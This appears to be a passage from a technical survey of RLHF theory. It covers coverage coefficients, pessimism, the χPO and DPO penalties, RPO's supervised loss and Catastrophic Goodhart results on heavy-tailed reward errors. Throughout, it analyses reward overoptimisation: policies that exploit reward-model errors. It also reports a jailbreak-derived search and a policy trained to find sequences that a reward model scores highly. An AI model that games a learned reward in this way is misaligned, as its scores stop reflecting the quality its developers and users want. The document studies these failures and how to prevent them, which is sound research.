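The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, the lowest possible value. A policy that always gives one response with reference probability p has a coefficient of 1/p, which is enormous for a long response because any particular long response is extremely improbable. A policy that spreads its probability over many good responses can have a much smaller coefficient. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses are good, and a new policy samples from the reference policy until it gets a good one. Each good response becomes 100 times as likely, so the coefficient is 100 however improbable the individual responses are. If another model wrote the compared responses, its probabilities replace those of π_ref in the denominator.

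### Covering every policy or only one

Let π̂ be the trained policy and π* any policy we want to compare it with. Suppose training simply maximised the learned reward. Then π̂ has at least as much learned reward as π*, and its regret in true reward can only come from reward errors under one policy or the other. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, and up to a constant factor,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C(π*) · m) + √(C(π̂) · m),

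where m is the reward model's mean squared error on pairs of responses from the reference policy.

We can choose a π* that the data cover well, but π̂ is whatever policy the optimiser finds, often in a region the data barely cover. To bound the last term before training, we would have to assume that every policy the optimiser might return has a low coefficient. This assumption is called all-policy coverage, or all-policy concentrability. It fails badly for language models, because they can represent policies that always give responses that are one-in-a-million in the data.

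A single-policy guarantee removes the last term. It holds for all comparison policies at once, and the bound for each one grows only with that policy's own coefficient. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, so given enough data, the trained policy can never do much worse than the reference policy, which is the no-harm standard. The trained policy must also nearly match any better policy that the data cover well. But the guarantee is weak for excellent policies that the data barely cover.

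### Pessimism

Single-policy guarantees usually come from pessimism, which means judging each option by a low estimate of its value that is still consistent with the data. Suppose people rated responses directly, with an error of about 1 per rating. A response with 5,000 ratings and a mean of 0.5 has an uncertainty of about 0.014, so its low estimate is about 0.486. A response with a single rating of 1 has an uncertainty of about 1, so its low estimate is about 0. A pessimistic learner therefore picks the response with 5,000 ratings, while a greedy learner picks the other because its mean is higher.

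*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines pessimism with the KL penalty. Its algorithm fits a reward model, subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from every score, and applies the usual exponential formula. If the model learns a separate value for each response, the allowance is proportional to 1/√π_ref(y), so a one-in-a-million response has 1,000 times as much subtracted from its score as a near-certain one. A KL penalty can therefore be part of a sound method if the method accounts for uncertainty separately.

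The allowance is hard to compute for a neural network because the network generalises between responses in ways that are hard to characterise. Zhao and colleagues point to heuristic approximations, but their theorem doesn't cover errors in those approximations. Huang and colleagues say nobody can faithfully implement the uncertainty bonus from an earlier method of this kind for a large language model. They look for a penalty that produces pessimism without an explicit estimate of uncertainty.

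### Why KL is too weak for this job

A chi-squared penalty is, up to constants, β times the coverage coefficient. That is the same quantity that controls the reward error, and the two can cancel. The trained policy's overestimated reward is at most √(C · m), and the penalty subtracts βC. Whatever the value of C,

√(C · m) − βC ≤ m/(4β),

because the left-hand side is largest when √C = √m/(2β). The unknown coverage of the trained policy has dropped out of the bound.

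The KL penalty does not allow this cancellation. For a policy that always gives one rare response, the KL divergence is log C. As the response gets rarer, C grows, and the difference between the possible error and the penalty, √(C · m) − β log C, grows without limit.

The optimal policies differ in the same way. With rewards between 0 and R, the largest possible probability ratio is about exp(R/β) under the KL penalty but only about 1 + R/β under Huang and colleagues' mixed penalty, which adds the chi-squared and KL divergences. For R = 1, ignoring constant factors, the limits are as follows.

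| β | KL penalty | Mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 21 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 101 |

A developer could avoid the lower rows by keeping β large, but a strong penalty also limits improvements that the data support. The policy can approach the best well-covered policy only if β shrinks as the data grow. Huang and colleagues' default β shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons, which gives around 0.01 for 10,000 comparisons if we ignore constants. At that value, the limit on the ratio under KL is far too high to be useful.

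### χPO and its guarantee

Huang and colleagues turn the mixed penalty into an algorithm, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), by changing one function in DPO. DPO relies on the fact that at the KL optimum, the reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. A similar identity holds for other penalties of the form E_ref[f(π/π_ref)], with the derivative f′ in place of the logarithm. For the mixed penalty, f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z, and its derivative is

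φ(z) = z + log z.

χPO therefore minimises the average over the comparisons of

−log σ(clip[β φ(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β φ(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))]),

where y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and the clip keeps the difference between −2R and 2R. Replacing φ(z) with log z and removing the clip gives DPO.

The extra z changes how far the policy must move to represent a given reward. Suppose β = 0.01 and one response should get a reward 1 higher than another whose probability has not changed. DPO must multiply the first response's probability by e¹⁰⁰, while χPO only has to multiply it by about 96. With χPO, the policy can therefore fit the same preferences without putting nearly all its probability on a rare response.

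The main theorem says that with probability at least 1 − δ, and for every comparison policy π* simultaneously,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V e^(2R) √(C(π*) · L/n) + β · C(π*) + V² e^(4R) L/(βn).

Here L = log(|Π|/δ), |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, V is the range of the rewards implicit in those policies, and ≲ means at most, up to a constant factor. The first term comes from reward errors on the comparison policy's responses, and the middle term is the performance lost because the penalty restrains training. The last term is overoptimisation, which has no coverage coefficient because of the cancellation above.

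If β is tuned for one comparison policy, only the leading term of the bound remains. The best β depends on unknown quantities, but a developer who knows R and V can set β = V e^(2R)√(L/n), which increases the bound by a factor of at most about √C(π*). For the no-harm standard, this choice does not increase the bound, because the reference policy's coefficient is 1.

### What the assumptions cost

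The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which e^R is the odds that people prefer the best possible response to the worst. When two responses differ greatly in reward, people almost always choose the same one, so the learner needs many comparisons to tell a difference of 7 from a difference of 8. Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence on R intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and note that all earlier analyses have it. The number of comparisons needed for a given regret scales with the square of e^(2R).

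| R | People who prefer the best response to the worst | e^(2R) | e^(4R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.4 | 55 |
| 3 | 95% | 403 | 163,000 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 7 | 99.9% | 1.2 million | 1.4 × 10¹² |

Suppose R = 3 and V = 6, training chooses among only 1,000 policies, and we want 95% confidence that the chosen policy is at most 0.3 worse than the reference policy. If we set the leading term to 0.3 and the hidden constant to 1, we need about 640 million comparisons, roughly 10,000 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues released. A real network would require far more, because counting the possible settings of a billion 16-bit parameters gives a value of L above ten billion. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how regret scales with coverage and data, but not for certifying a particular model. Worst-case bounds of this kind are often very loose, so actual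 regret may be far lower.

The theorem also requires the policy class to contain the regularised optimum for the true reward. Nobody can check this directly without knowing the true reward, though a large network makes it more plausible. Coverage is a milder requirement, since poor coverage of a comparison policy only weakens the bound for that policy.

Bounded implicit rewards are hard to ensure. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues warn that clipping the policies directly may remove the regularised optimum from the policy class, and that enforcing bounded rewards properly would require checking every pair of responses. They also analyse a version with a separate reward model, whose scores are easy to clip. This version removes V from the bound, but it requires changing the penalty further and a reinforcement learning step that nearly finds the optimum.

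### A case where no β works well for DPO

In the earlier example with two rare responses, a larger β kept the KL-regularised policy safe. Huang and colleagues extend that example to two equally common prompts that share one β, where one prompt requires a larger β and the other a smaller one. On each prompt, the reference policy has the same probabilities as before, but a single filler response replaces the other worthless responses.

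On one prompt, the safe response has a slightly higher reward than every other response, 0.05 against 0 when n = 1,000. The reward model reflects this difference, but the policy strongly favors the safe response only if β is small. The other prompt repeats the earlier example, where the safe response has a reward of 0.5 and one of the two rare responses has a reward of 1. There is at least a 6% chance that no comparison includes a rare response. In that case, the reward model may again overrate the wrong rare response, and a small β leads the policy to favor it.

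The table shows the regret of each exact optimum relative to always choosing the safe response, when n = 1,000 and the reward model has made this mistake. The reference policy's regret is 0.137, so any higher figure means training made the policy worse.

| β | Regret with KL | Regret with the mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| 0.05 | 0.246 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.250 | 0.007 |

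KL does better at the larger values of β because the mixed penalty is more conservative there. But KL's lowest regret at any β is about 0.025. In the version of the problem for a million comparisons, its lowest regret is still about 0.006, while the mixed penalty's is about 0.00003. Huang and colleagues prove that KL's regret is at least of order 1/log n even at the best β, so halving this lower bound requires squaring the number of comparisons. The upper bound for χPO falls as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it.

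This result is weaker than "DPO always fails". The regret still tends to zero if β falls to zero slowly enough as n grows. The construction also uses a different reward for the safe response at each n and breaks the tie between the two reward models in the harmful direction. The lower rows of the table are more worrying for a developer, because there a modest error in setting β makes the trained model worse than the reference.

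### The summarisation experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on the Reddit summarisation data. They started from a supervised Pythia model with one billion parameters, and GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries against the dataset's reference summaries on 512 prompts. The win rates below are averages over three random seeds.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
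| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The top row is a standard setup for DPO, and the difference there is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 percentage points. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates too little regularisation or too much training, though it still got worse after four passes at β = 0.05. Its policies also stayed closer to the reference than DPO's at the same β, so the same β does not regularise both methods equally.

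The tested algorithm also differs from the one in the theorem. Because large probability ratios made training unstable, Huang and colleagues replaced z + log z with a clipped version of z^α + γ log z and searched over two values each of α and γ. Their listed settings suggest they used α = ¼ in five of the six rows. They say that such penalties also have single-policy guarantees, with a slower rate, but do not write out the proof. They did no equivalent search for DPO, which has no matching parameters. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a penalty stronger than KL limits overoptimisation, but provides less evidence about the version of χPO in the theorem.

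### Preferences that no single reward explains

Every guarantee so far assumes that one reward function explains people's choices. Real preferences may instead be cyclic, in that majorities might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because different groups care about different things. No assignment of scores can reproduce this pattern, and there may be no best response. A common alternative goal is the minimax winner, a policy whose lowest win rate against any rival is as high as possible.

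Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough to find a minimax winner, a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. They construct two problems that differ only in people's preferences. In each, some minimax winner makes no response more than twice as likely as the data-generating policy does. Yet for every algorithm and any number of comparisons from that data-generating policy, in at least one of the two problems some rival beats the learned policy about 53% of the time or more, on average over datasets. This advantage is small, but removing it requires a different source of data. To know that a policy has no strong rival, the learner needs information about how rivals perform against it, including rivals that the data do not cover.

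An iterative form of χPO works under a stronger assumption. For any policy, the data must cover some opponent that does nearly as well against that policy as the best opponent does. This is weaker than requiring the data to cover every policy, but a developer cannot easily verify it, because an opponent the data don't cover might do much better than any covered one.

### Whether a supervised loss is enough

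A rival proposal keeps DPO's logarithm and adds supervised training. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) motivates it with an example that has three possible responses, A, B and C. The dataset contains one comparison, in which a person preferred A to B, and C never appears. With a uniform reference policy, DPO minimises log(1 + [π(B)/π(A)]^β), so any policy with π(B) = 0 is optimal, including one that gives C half the time. Adding the supervised loss −log π(A) makes the policy that always gives A the only optimum.

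Liu and colleagues base their theory on a game in which the learner picks a policy and an adversary then picks the reward function that makes that policy look worst. The adversary incurs a penalty if the reward function fits the human choices badly. A policy that relies on a high score that the data don't support does poorly, because the adversary can lower that score with little penalty. They prove that this method has a single-policy guarantee in true reward, with regret that shrinks as 1/√n.

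The game is hard to run on a language model, so Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) reverses the order. The adversary picks the reward function first, and the learner responds with the KL-regularised optimum, which has a closed form. After DPO's change of variables, the objective becomes the DPO loss plus a weighted supervised loss. The reversal preserves the guarantee if the reward class meets a convexity condition. For any two reward functions in the class and any weighting of them, the class must contain a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of theirs under every policy.

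Huang and colleagues use the same two-prompt example to show that the guarantee fails without this condition. Two reward functions fit the data equally well, and each gives a score of 1 to a different rare response. If the learner moves first, the adversary can punish a policy that favours either response. If the adversary moves first, it must give one of them a score of 1, and the learner exploits that choice. The average of the two functions would solve the problem by scoring both rare responses at 0.5, the same as the safe one, but this average is not in the class. The supervised loss does not help, because the two resulting policies are equally likely to produce the responses in the data.

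Reward functions that are linear in fixed features satisfy the condition. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because representing the average of two networks' outputs usually requires a larger network. Huang and colleagues' objection therefore refutes the claim that a supervised loss provably suffices for language models. The loss might still help in practice if a large network comes close enough to satisfying the condition.

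Liu and colleagues' experiments are encouraging but not decisive. They tested two families of models with about seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's 56% of the time for one family and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples, with a standard error of up to about four points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 questions, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for one family but only from 15.4% to 15.5% for the other. DPO tends to reduce the probability of the chosen responses during training, and RPO kept it notably higher.

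### Sharper bounds for KL

More recent work proves faster rates for KL-regularised learning. These results need not contradict the case against KL, since they all assume coverage and the latest also use pessimism. Wu, Thareja and colleagues trace them in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025). A 2023 analysis got an error of order 1/√n under single-policy coverage, and a 2024 analysis got 1/n but needed all-policy coverage. Zhao and colleagues then achieved 1/n under single-policy coverage, using the pessimistic algorithm described above. Wu and colleagues extend this to preference labels with random noise added for privacy, and they also use pessimism and assume single-policy coverage.

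These results measure error on the regularised objective, J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where J uses the true reward. If a trained policy is within ε of the best possible value of J_β, then for every policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − ε.

Setting π = π_ref shows that the trained policy is at most ε worse than the reference, so the fast rate also applies to the no-harm standard. Achieving low regret against a better policy requires more data. If that policy is 5 nats from the reference, β must be at most ε/5 to keep the middle term from exceeding ε. Zhao and colleagues' sample size is proportional to 1/(βε), so with β = ε/5 it is proportional to 1/ε², and the fast rate no longer has an advantage.

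The coverage assumption applies to the policy that is optimal for the true reward under regularisation. Zhao and colleagues prove that in the worst case the required sample size is proportional to this policy's coverage, which they measure by the largest probability ratio. That ratio can be as high as exp(R/β). *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) likewise describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient in this setting.

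For the chi-squared penalty, Zhao and colleagues obtain an error of order 1/n without assuming coverage or using explicit pessimism. But the corresponding inequality for true reward subtracts β times the chi-squared divergence of the comparison policy, so poor coverage still raises the regret, as it does through the term β · C(π*) in χPO's theorem.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) drops pessimism even for KL, and reports the same fast rate under single-policy coverage for both Bradley–Terry and general preferences. The proof relies on the KL penalty keeping every candidate optimum within a bounded probability ratio of the reference policy. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, that ratio can be as large as 485 million, so the result need not conflict with a failure of KL at 1,000 comparisons. The result for general preferences also need not conflict with Huang and colleagues' impossibility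 theorem, because it concerns a regularised goal and the theorem concerns the unregularised minimax winner.

*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) assumes coverage only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, on the grounds that training stays within that limit anyway. This assumption is weaker than coverage of all policies, but the KL limit does not guarantee it, so the developer still has to assume that poorly covered policies within the limit do not matter. For example, a policy only 0.1 nats from the reference can have a coverage coefficient of about 140 if it favours an event that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, and about 22 million if that probability is 10⁻¹².

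When a policy acts over several steps, the data must cover the states it reaches as well as the actions it chooses there. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) assumes that the data cover the occupancy measure of the regularised optimum, and allows the policy that collected the data to differ from the reference. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) reports that the best earlier upper bound for small problems of this kind is of order H⁷SAC*/(βε) transitions, where H is the number of steps (H⁷ is ten million at ten steps), S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and C* is the coverage of the regularised optimum.

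In general, no algorithm that learns only from a fixed set of comparisons can remove the dependence on coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for all such methods, including DPO. In the worst case, the KL divergence from the target policy to the learned one is at least of order C/n, up to a ceiling set by the dimension of the problem, where C is the target's coverage coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. If C is a million, the bound rules out a small error until the learner has on the order of a million comparisons. Collecting new labels on the policy's own responses during training avoids the bound, because the dataset is then no longer fixed.

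## Heavy-tailed reward errors

The coverage guarantees assume that rewards stay within a known range. Without that assumption, a KL penalty can fail more severely, because a policy's learned reward may grow without limit while its KL divergence from the reference policy shrinks to zero. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this happens when the learned reward is heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They call the outcome catastrophic when the learned reward grows without limit but the true reward ends up no higher than under the reference policy.

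As before, split the learned reward into true reward and error, r̂ = r + e. The tail of r̂ is the probability P(r̂ > x) that a response from the reference policy scores above x, for large x. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

e^(sx) · P(r̂ > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every s > 0,

which means that extreme scores become rare more slowly than any exponential rate. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed. Normal, exponential and bounded distributions are light-tailed.

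### A large gain for almost no divergence

Theorem 1 starts from any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean. Pick a high threshold t and a constant c, and raise the total probability of scores above t to c/t. Scores above t keep their proportions to one another, and so do scores below it. The mean rises by at least about c, because the construction moves probability c/t onto scores that all exceed t. With p = P(r̂ > t) and q = c/t, the cost is

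KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] ≤ (c/t) · ln(1/p).

In a heavy-tailed distribution, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, the gain can be as large as we like.

Take scores with P(r̂ > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1. Their mean is 1.5, and the scores above t average 1.5t.

| t | c | Probability of a score above t, before and after | Rise in mean score | KL (nats) | Average probability ratio |
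|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10⁻⁹, 10⁻³ | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 10⁻¹⁸, 10⁻⁵ | 15 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁹ | 100 | 10⁻²⁷, 10⁻⁷ | 150 | 0.000005 | 10¹³ |

Each row raises the mean ten times as much as the row above it, with far less KL divergence. With the exponential tail e⁻ˣ, the divergence would instead grow roughly in proportion to the gain. The settings in the first row would raise the mean by 1 with about 1 nat of divergence, and those in the second row would raise it by 10 with about 10 nats.

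A stronger penalty doesn't help, since even β = 100 would subtract only 1.3, 0.03 and 0.0005 from the three gains. The penalised objective therefore has no finite maximum at any β, and the closed form for the optimum doesn't apply because its normalising constant Z is infinite.

The true reward cannot follow the learned reward upwards if its own upper tail is light. For every s > 0 at which the average on the right is finite,

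J(π) − J(π_ref) ≤ [KL + ln E_ref[exp(s(r − J(π_ref)))]] / s.

If the true reward is normal with standard deviation σ, the best choice of s makes this bound σ√(2 · KL). The policies in the table could then gain at most 0.16σ, 0.024σ and 0.003σ in true reward, but the bound does not limit losses. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a blog post on the same result, warns that a heavy-tailed true reward could even go to minus infinity. This requires a heavy lower tail, meaning that extreme harms are not rare enough to prevent it.

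The last column of the table grows while the KL divergence shrinks, so a limit on the average probability ratio would rule out these policies. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits how much the learned reward can rise. The log of the average ratio is one such divergence. The theorem covers tails such as exp(−√x) but not power laws. For the power law in the table, which has finite variance, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a similar limit. Both bounds apply to the learned reward and don't guarantee that the true reward improves.

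### From scores to text

A language model chooses tokens rather than scores, so the proof also requires a policy that produces the new distribution of scores. Theorem 3 constructs one by multiplying the probability of every response that scores above t by one factor, and that of every other response by another. The relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions over responses equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions over scores.

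A model can sample from the new distribution one token at a time by giving each possible next token its probability under that distribution, given the response so far. This works because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text. The proof does not cover agents whose actions have random effects.

### Whether training would find such a policy

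The theorem proves that these bad policies exist, but not that training finds them or that every policy with a high penalised reward is bad. Kwa and colleagues describe the bad policies as one family of high-performing policies among others. They think it is more likely that the learned reward and the KL divergence both grow during training, which could also bring a high true reward.

One obstacle is that training may never sample such extreme rewards. In the first row of the table, the reference policy scores above 1,000 once in a billion responses, so two million training samples would have only a 0.2% chance of including such a score. The blog post points out that a policy of this kind is hard to recognise from its behaviour, since it matches the reference policy almost all the time. A reader objected in the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* that rewards large enough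 to change the policy would be easy to spot as outliers during training. The author agreed and changed "impossible" to "difficult" in the post, but remained concerned about future training methods whose reward records people could not inspect. The objection is a good one for current methods, provided that somebody looks at the outliers.

Training can reach extreme rewards when small steps lead to them. Kwa and colleagues trained the one-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the penalty to aim for a KL divergence of 0.5, yet the learned reward passed one billion, and the completions filled up with "the". Because the researchers designed the error and did not clip the rewards, the run shows that this failure can occur in PPO, but not how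 common it is.

For training with a fixed KL target, they also argue informally that the true reward would probably end up near its starting value. A policy can exploit errors more often, exploit more severe errors, or give better ordinary answers. Once severe errors add enough reward, the policy gains more by giving up improvements in ordinary answers than by exploiting errors less often. They present this as a conjecture about a toy model.

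### Independent errors

The penalty works well if the error is independent of the true reward under the reference policy and both have sufficiently light tails. The optimum multiplies each response's probability by exp(r̂/β), which equals exp(r/β) · exp(e/β). Under independence, the second factor has the same average at every level of true reward, so it cancels when we rescale the probabilities to sum to one. What remains is

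E_πβ[r] = E_ref[r · exp(r/β)] / E_ref[exp(r/β)],

exactly the mean true reward that training on r itself would give at the same β. The errors still inflate the score and use up KL divergence. If r and e are independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the optimum at β = 0.5 has a learned reward of 4, a true reward of 2 and a KL divergence of 4 nats. Without errors, the same true reward would have cost 2 nats.

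The cancellation requires E_ref[exp(r/β)] and E_ref[exp(e/β)] to be finite. Both are finite at every β for normal and bounded variables, but only at β above 1 for the exponential tail exp(−x), which still counts as light. At β = 1 or below, the penalised objective is unbounded again. A result about the limit as β goes to zero therefore needs every exponential moment to be finite, which is a stronger condition than light tails.

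Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 4 does not account for this. According to the theorem, the mean true reward at the optimum goes to infinity as β goes to zero, provided that r and e are light-tailed, r has no upper bound, and r̂ has a continuous distribution. Independence appears in the heading above the theorem but not in its statement, which is false without it. For example, if r is normal and e = −2r, then r̂ = −r, and the mean true reward at the optimum goes to minus infinity as β goes to zero. The printed proof is also circular. It splits responses at the median learned reward, derives a lower bound that contains half the mean true reward, and then assumes that this term is infinite, which is what it was supposed to prove.

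The conclusion is nonetheless correct when r and e are independent and all the exponential moments are finite. Write s = 1/β and M(s) = E_ref[exp(s · r)]. The mean true reward at the optimum is the derivative of ln M(s). Since ln M is convex and equals zero at s = 0, its derivative is at least ln M(s)/s. For any level a that r exceeds with positive probability, M(s) is at least e^(sa) · P(r > a), and therefore

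E_πβ[r] ≥ a − β · ln(1/P(r > a)).

As β goes to zero, the right-hand side approaches a, and a can be arbitrarily high if the true reward is unbounded.

Heavy-tailed errors can be a problem even when they are independent of the true reward, and not only under a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also study selection, in which we keep only responses with a learned reward above some threshold, much as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean true reward of the selected responses returns to the reference mean as the threshold rises, because an extreme score is far more likely to come from one huge error than from a high true reward. The cap on a quantilizer's probability ratio limits the harm in this case but does not produce an improvement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024)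 likewise proves that the effect of optimising a measure depends critically on the tail of its discrepancy from the goal.

Simulations of best-of-n sampling were consistent with this. Kwa and colleagues drew true rewards and errors from known distributions and raised n to 65,536. With normal errors, the true reward of the chosen sample kept rising. In five of six combinations with lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then began to fall when n reached roughly 100 to 1,000. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose significantly above zero.

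### Errors that depend on the true reward

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice. A natural weaker assumption is that errors are unbiased, meaning that the mean error is zero at every level of true reward. That assumption is not enough, even when all the tails are light.

In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so very high scores come almost entirely from responses in that band. As the score threshold rises, the mean true reward of responses above it approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because a response near the top of the band needs a smaller error to pass the threshold. The example still refutes the weaker assumption, since the mean true reward does not grow without limit.

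Moving the noisy band to between −1 and 0 makes the limit 0, the reference policy's mean, so none of the gain remains. The KL-regularised optimum has the same limit but does worse before approaching it. Its mean true reward is 0.38 at β = 2, 0.36 at β = 1 and −0.28 at β = 0.5, then rises slowly towards 0 as β falls further.

The one-in-a-million response from earlier is a more severe case of dependence between the error and the true reward. Its rewards are bounded, so every exponential moment is finite, but light tails don't protect against an error like this one, where the error of 21 occurs exactly when the true reward is −1.

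Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what dependence does when r and e are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the true reward, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The mean true reward of responses that score above a high threshold m is then approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The assumption that a is greater than b guarantees that a + c is positive, so the true reward rises with the threshold. If the errors vary more than the true reward does, the true reward can fall as the threshold rises. For example, with a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25m.

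They also construct a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the true reward is small. Selecting for high scores then pushes the true reward down to its minimum, whereas an independent error would have left it at its mean. Within this family of errors, a lighter power-law tail reduces the true reward faster. The damage therefore depends on which responses receive the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

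### Measured tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Pythia's scores looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimator uses the largest observations to estimate 1/k for a tail of the form x⁻ᵏ. It gave about 0.20 over part of the range, which would have meant a tail of x⁻⁵ if the value had been steady, but it fluctuated elsewhere.

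Random tokens are a poor stand-in for a reference policy, so the researchers also sampled 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens from Llama 2 7B-chat and scored them with Starling. The scores looked roughly normally distributed. Hill estimates should settle on a value if the tail is heavy, but these never did.

To look further into the tail, they ran a gradient-guided search for token sequences with high Starling scores, using a technique developed for jailbreaking. The best sequence scored 2.24, against a mean for Llama of about −0.33 (the value their arithmetic implies), and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.026 in mean reward and diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could produce only the highest-scoring 1.6 in a million of Llama's responses, which would raise the mean by almost five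 standard deviations if the scores are normal. The search therefore found nothing like the enormous rewards at small divergence in Theorem 1.

Kwa and colleagues infer from the light-tailed scores that the errors are probably light-tailed too, since any heavy tails in r and e would have to cancel in the sum. They add that the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The 16,000 samples could also easily miss rare responses, since a one-in-a-million response had only a 1.6% chance of appearing among them.

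Estimating the shape of a tail from a few extreme values is also imprecise. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) uses a shape parameter ξ that is positive for heavy tails, zero for exponential ones and negative for bounded ones. The standard estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n for n observations above the threshold. For the top 1% of 16,000 scores, the standard error near ξ = 0 would be 0.08, so an exponential tail would be hard to distinguish from one proportional to x⁻⁷. The paper also notes that Kwa and colleagues measured the tail across a population of queries, not for a single prompt. A reward model could be light-tailed on most prompts and heavy-tailed on a few.

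More recent measurements agree with the 2024 ones for ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) used an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model to score partial solutions to competition mathematics problems, sampled from a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In nine additional test cases, a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores well, although the rest of the distribution was far from normal. The top 20% is much less extreme than the top one in a million, however. Zhang and colleagues also say that common open reward models often appear light-tailed on the kinds of prompts they were trained for.

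Results from deliberate attacks are less reassuring. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to find arbitrary token sequences that a Skywork reward model would score highly, with the prompt removed from the reward model's input. Under a KL penalty, the policy's scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's rating of its outputs eventually fell. A Rényi penalty reduced both effects. But they used β = 1 for both penalties, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi penalty was also stricter. They also measured the tail for the trained policy, while Theorem 1 concerns the reference policy. Still, the experiment shows that a reward model with well-behaved scores on ordinary text can give extreme scores on other token sequences.

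Papers use "heavy tail" in different senses. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates tails separately for each prompt, but uses "heavy" to mean that many responses score close to 1, the maximum reward. Because its rewards lie between 0 and 1, their distribution cannot satisfy the condition in Theorem 1.

### Bounded and clipped rewards

Real rewards are bounded, because a model with a limited context length can produce only finitely many responses. One of them has the highest score, so the penalised objective has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues agree, and call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its actual range.

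Whether a bound on the reward helps depends on how low it is. Clipping the power-law scores at 2,000 would reduce the gain in the table's first row only from 1.5 to 1.4. If rewards span a range R, no policy can change the mean learned reward by more than R√(KL/2). At 0.013 nats, this limit is 0.8 for a range of 10 and 80 for a range of 1,000. At 10 nats, the limit exceeds R and so rules out no possible change, which means even a low bound does not make an ordinary RLHF run safe.

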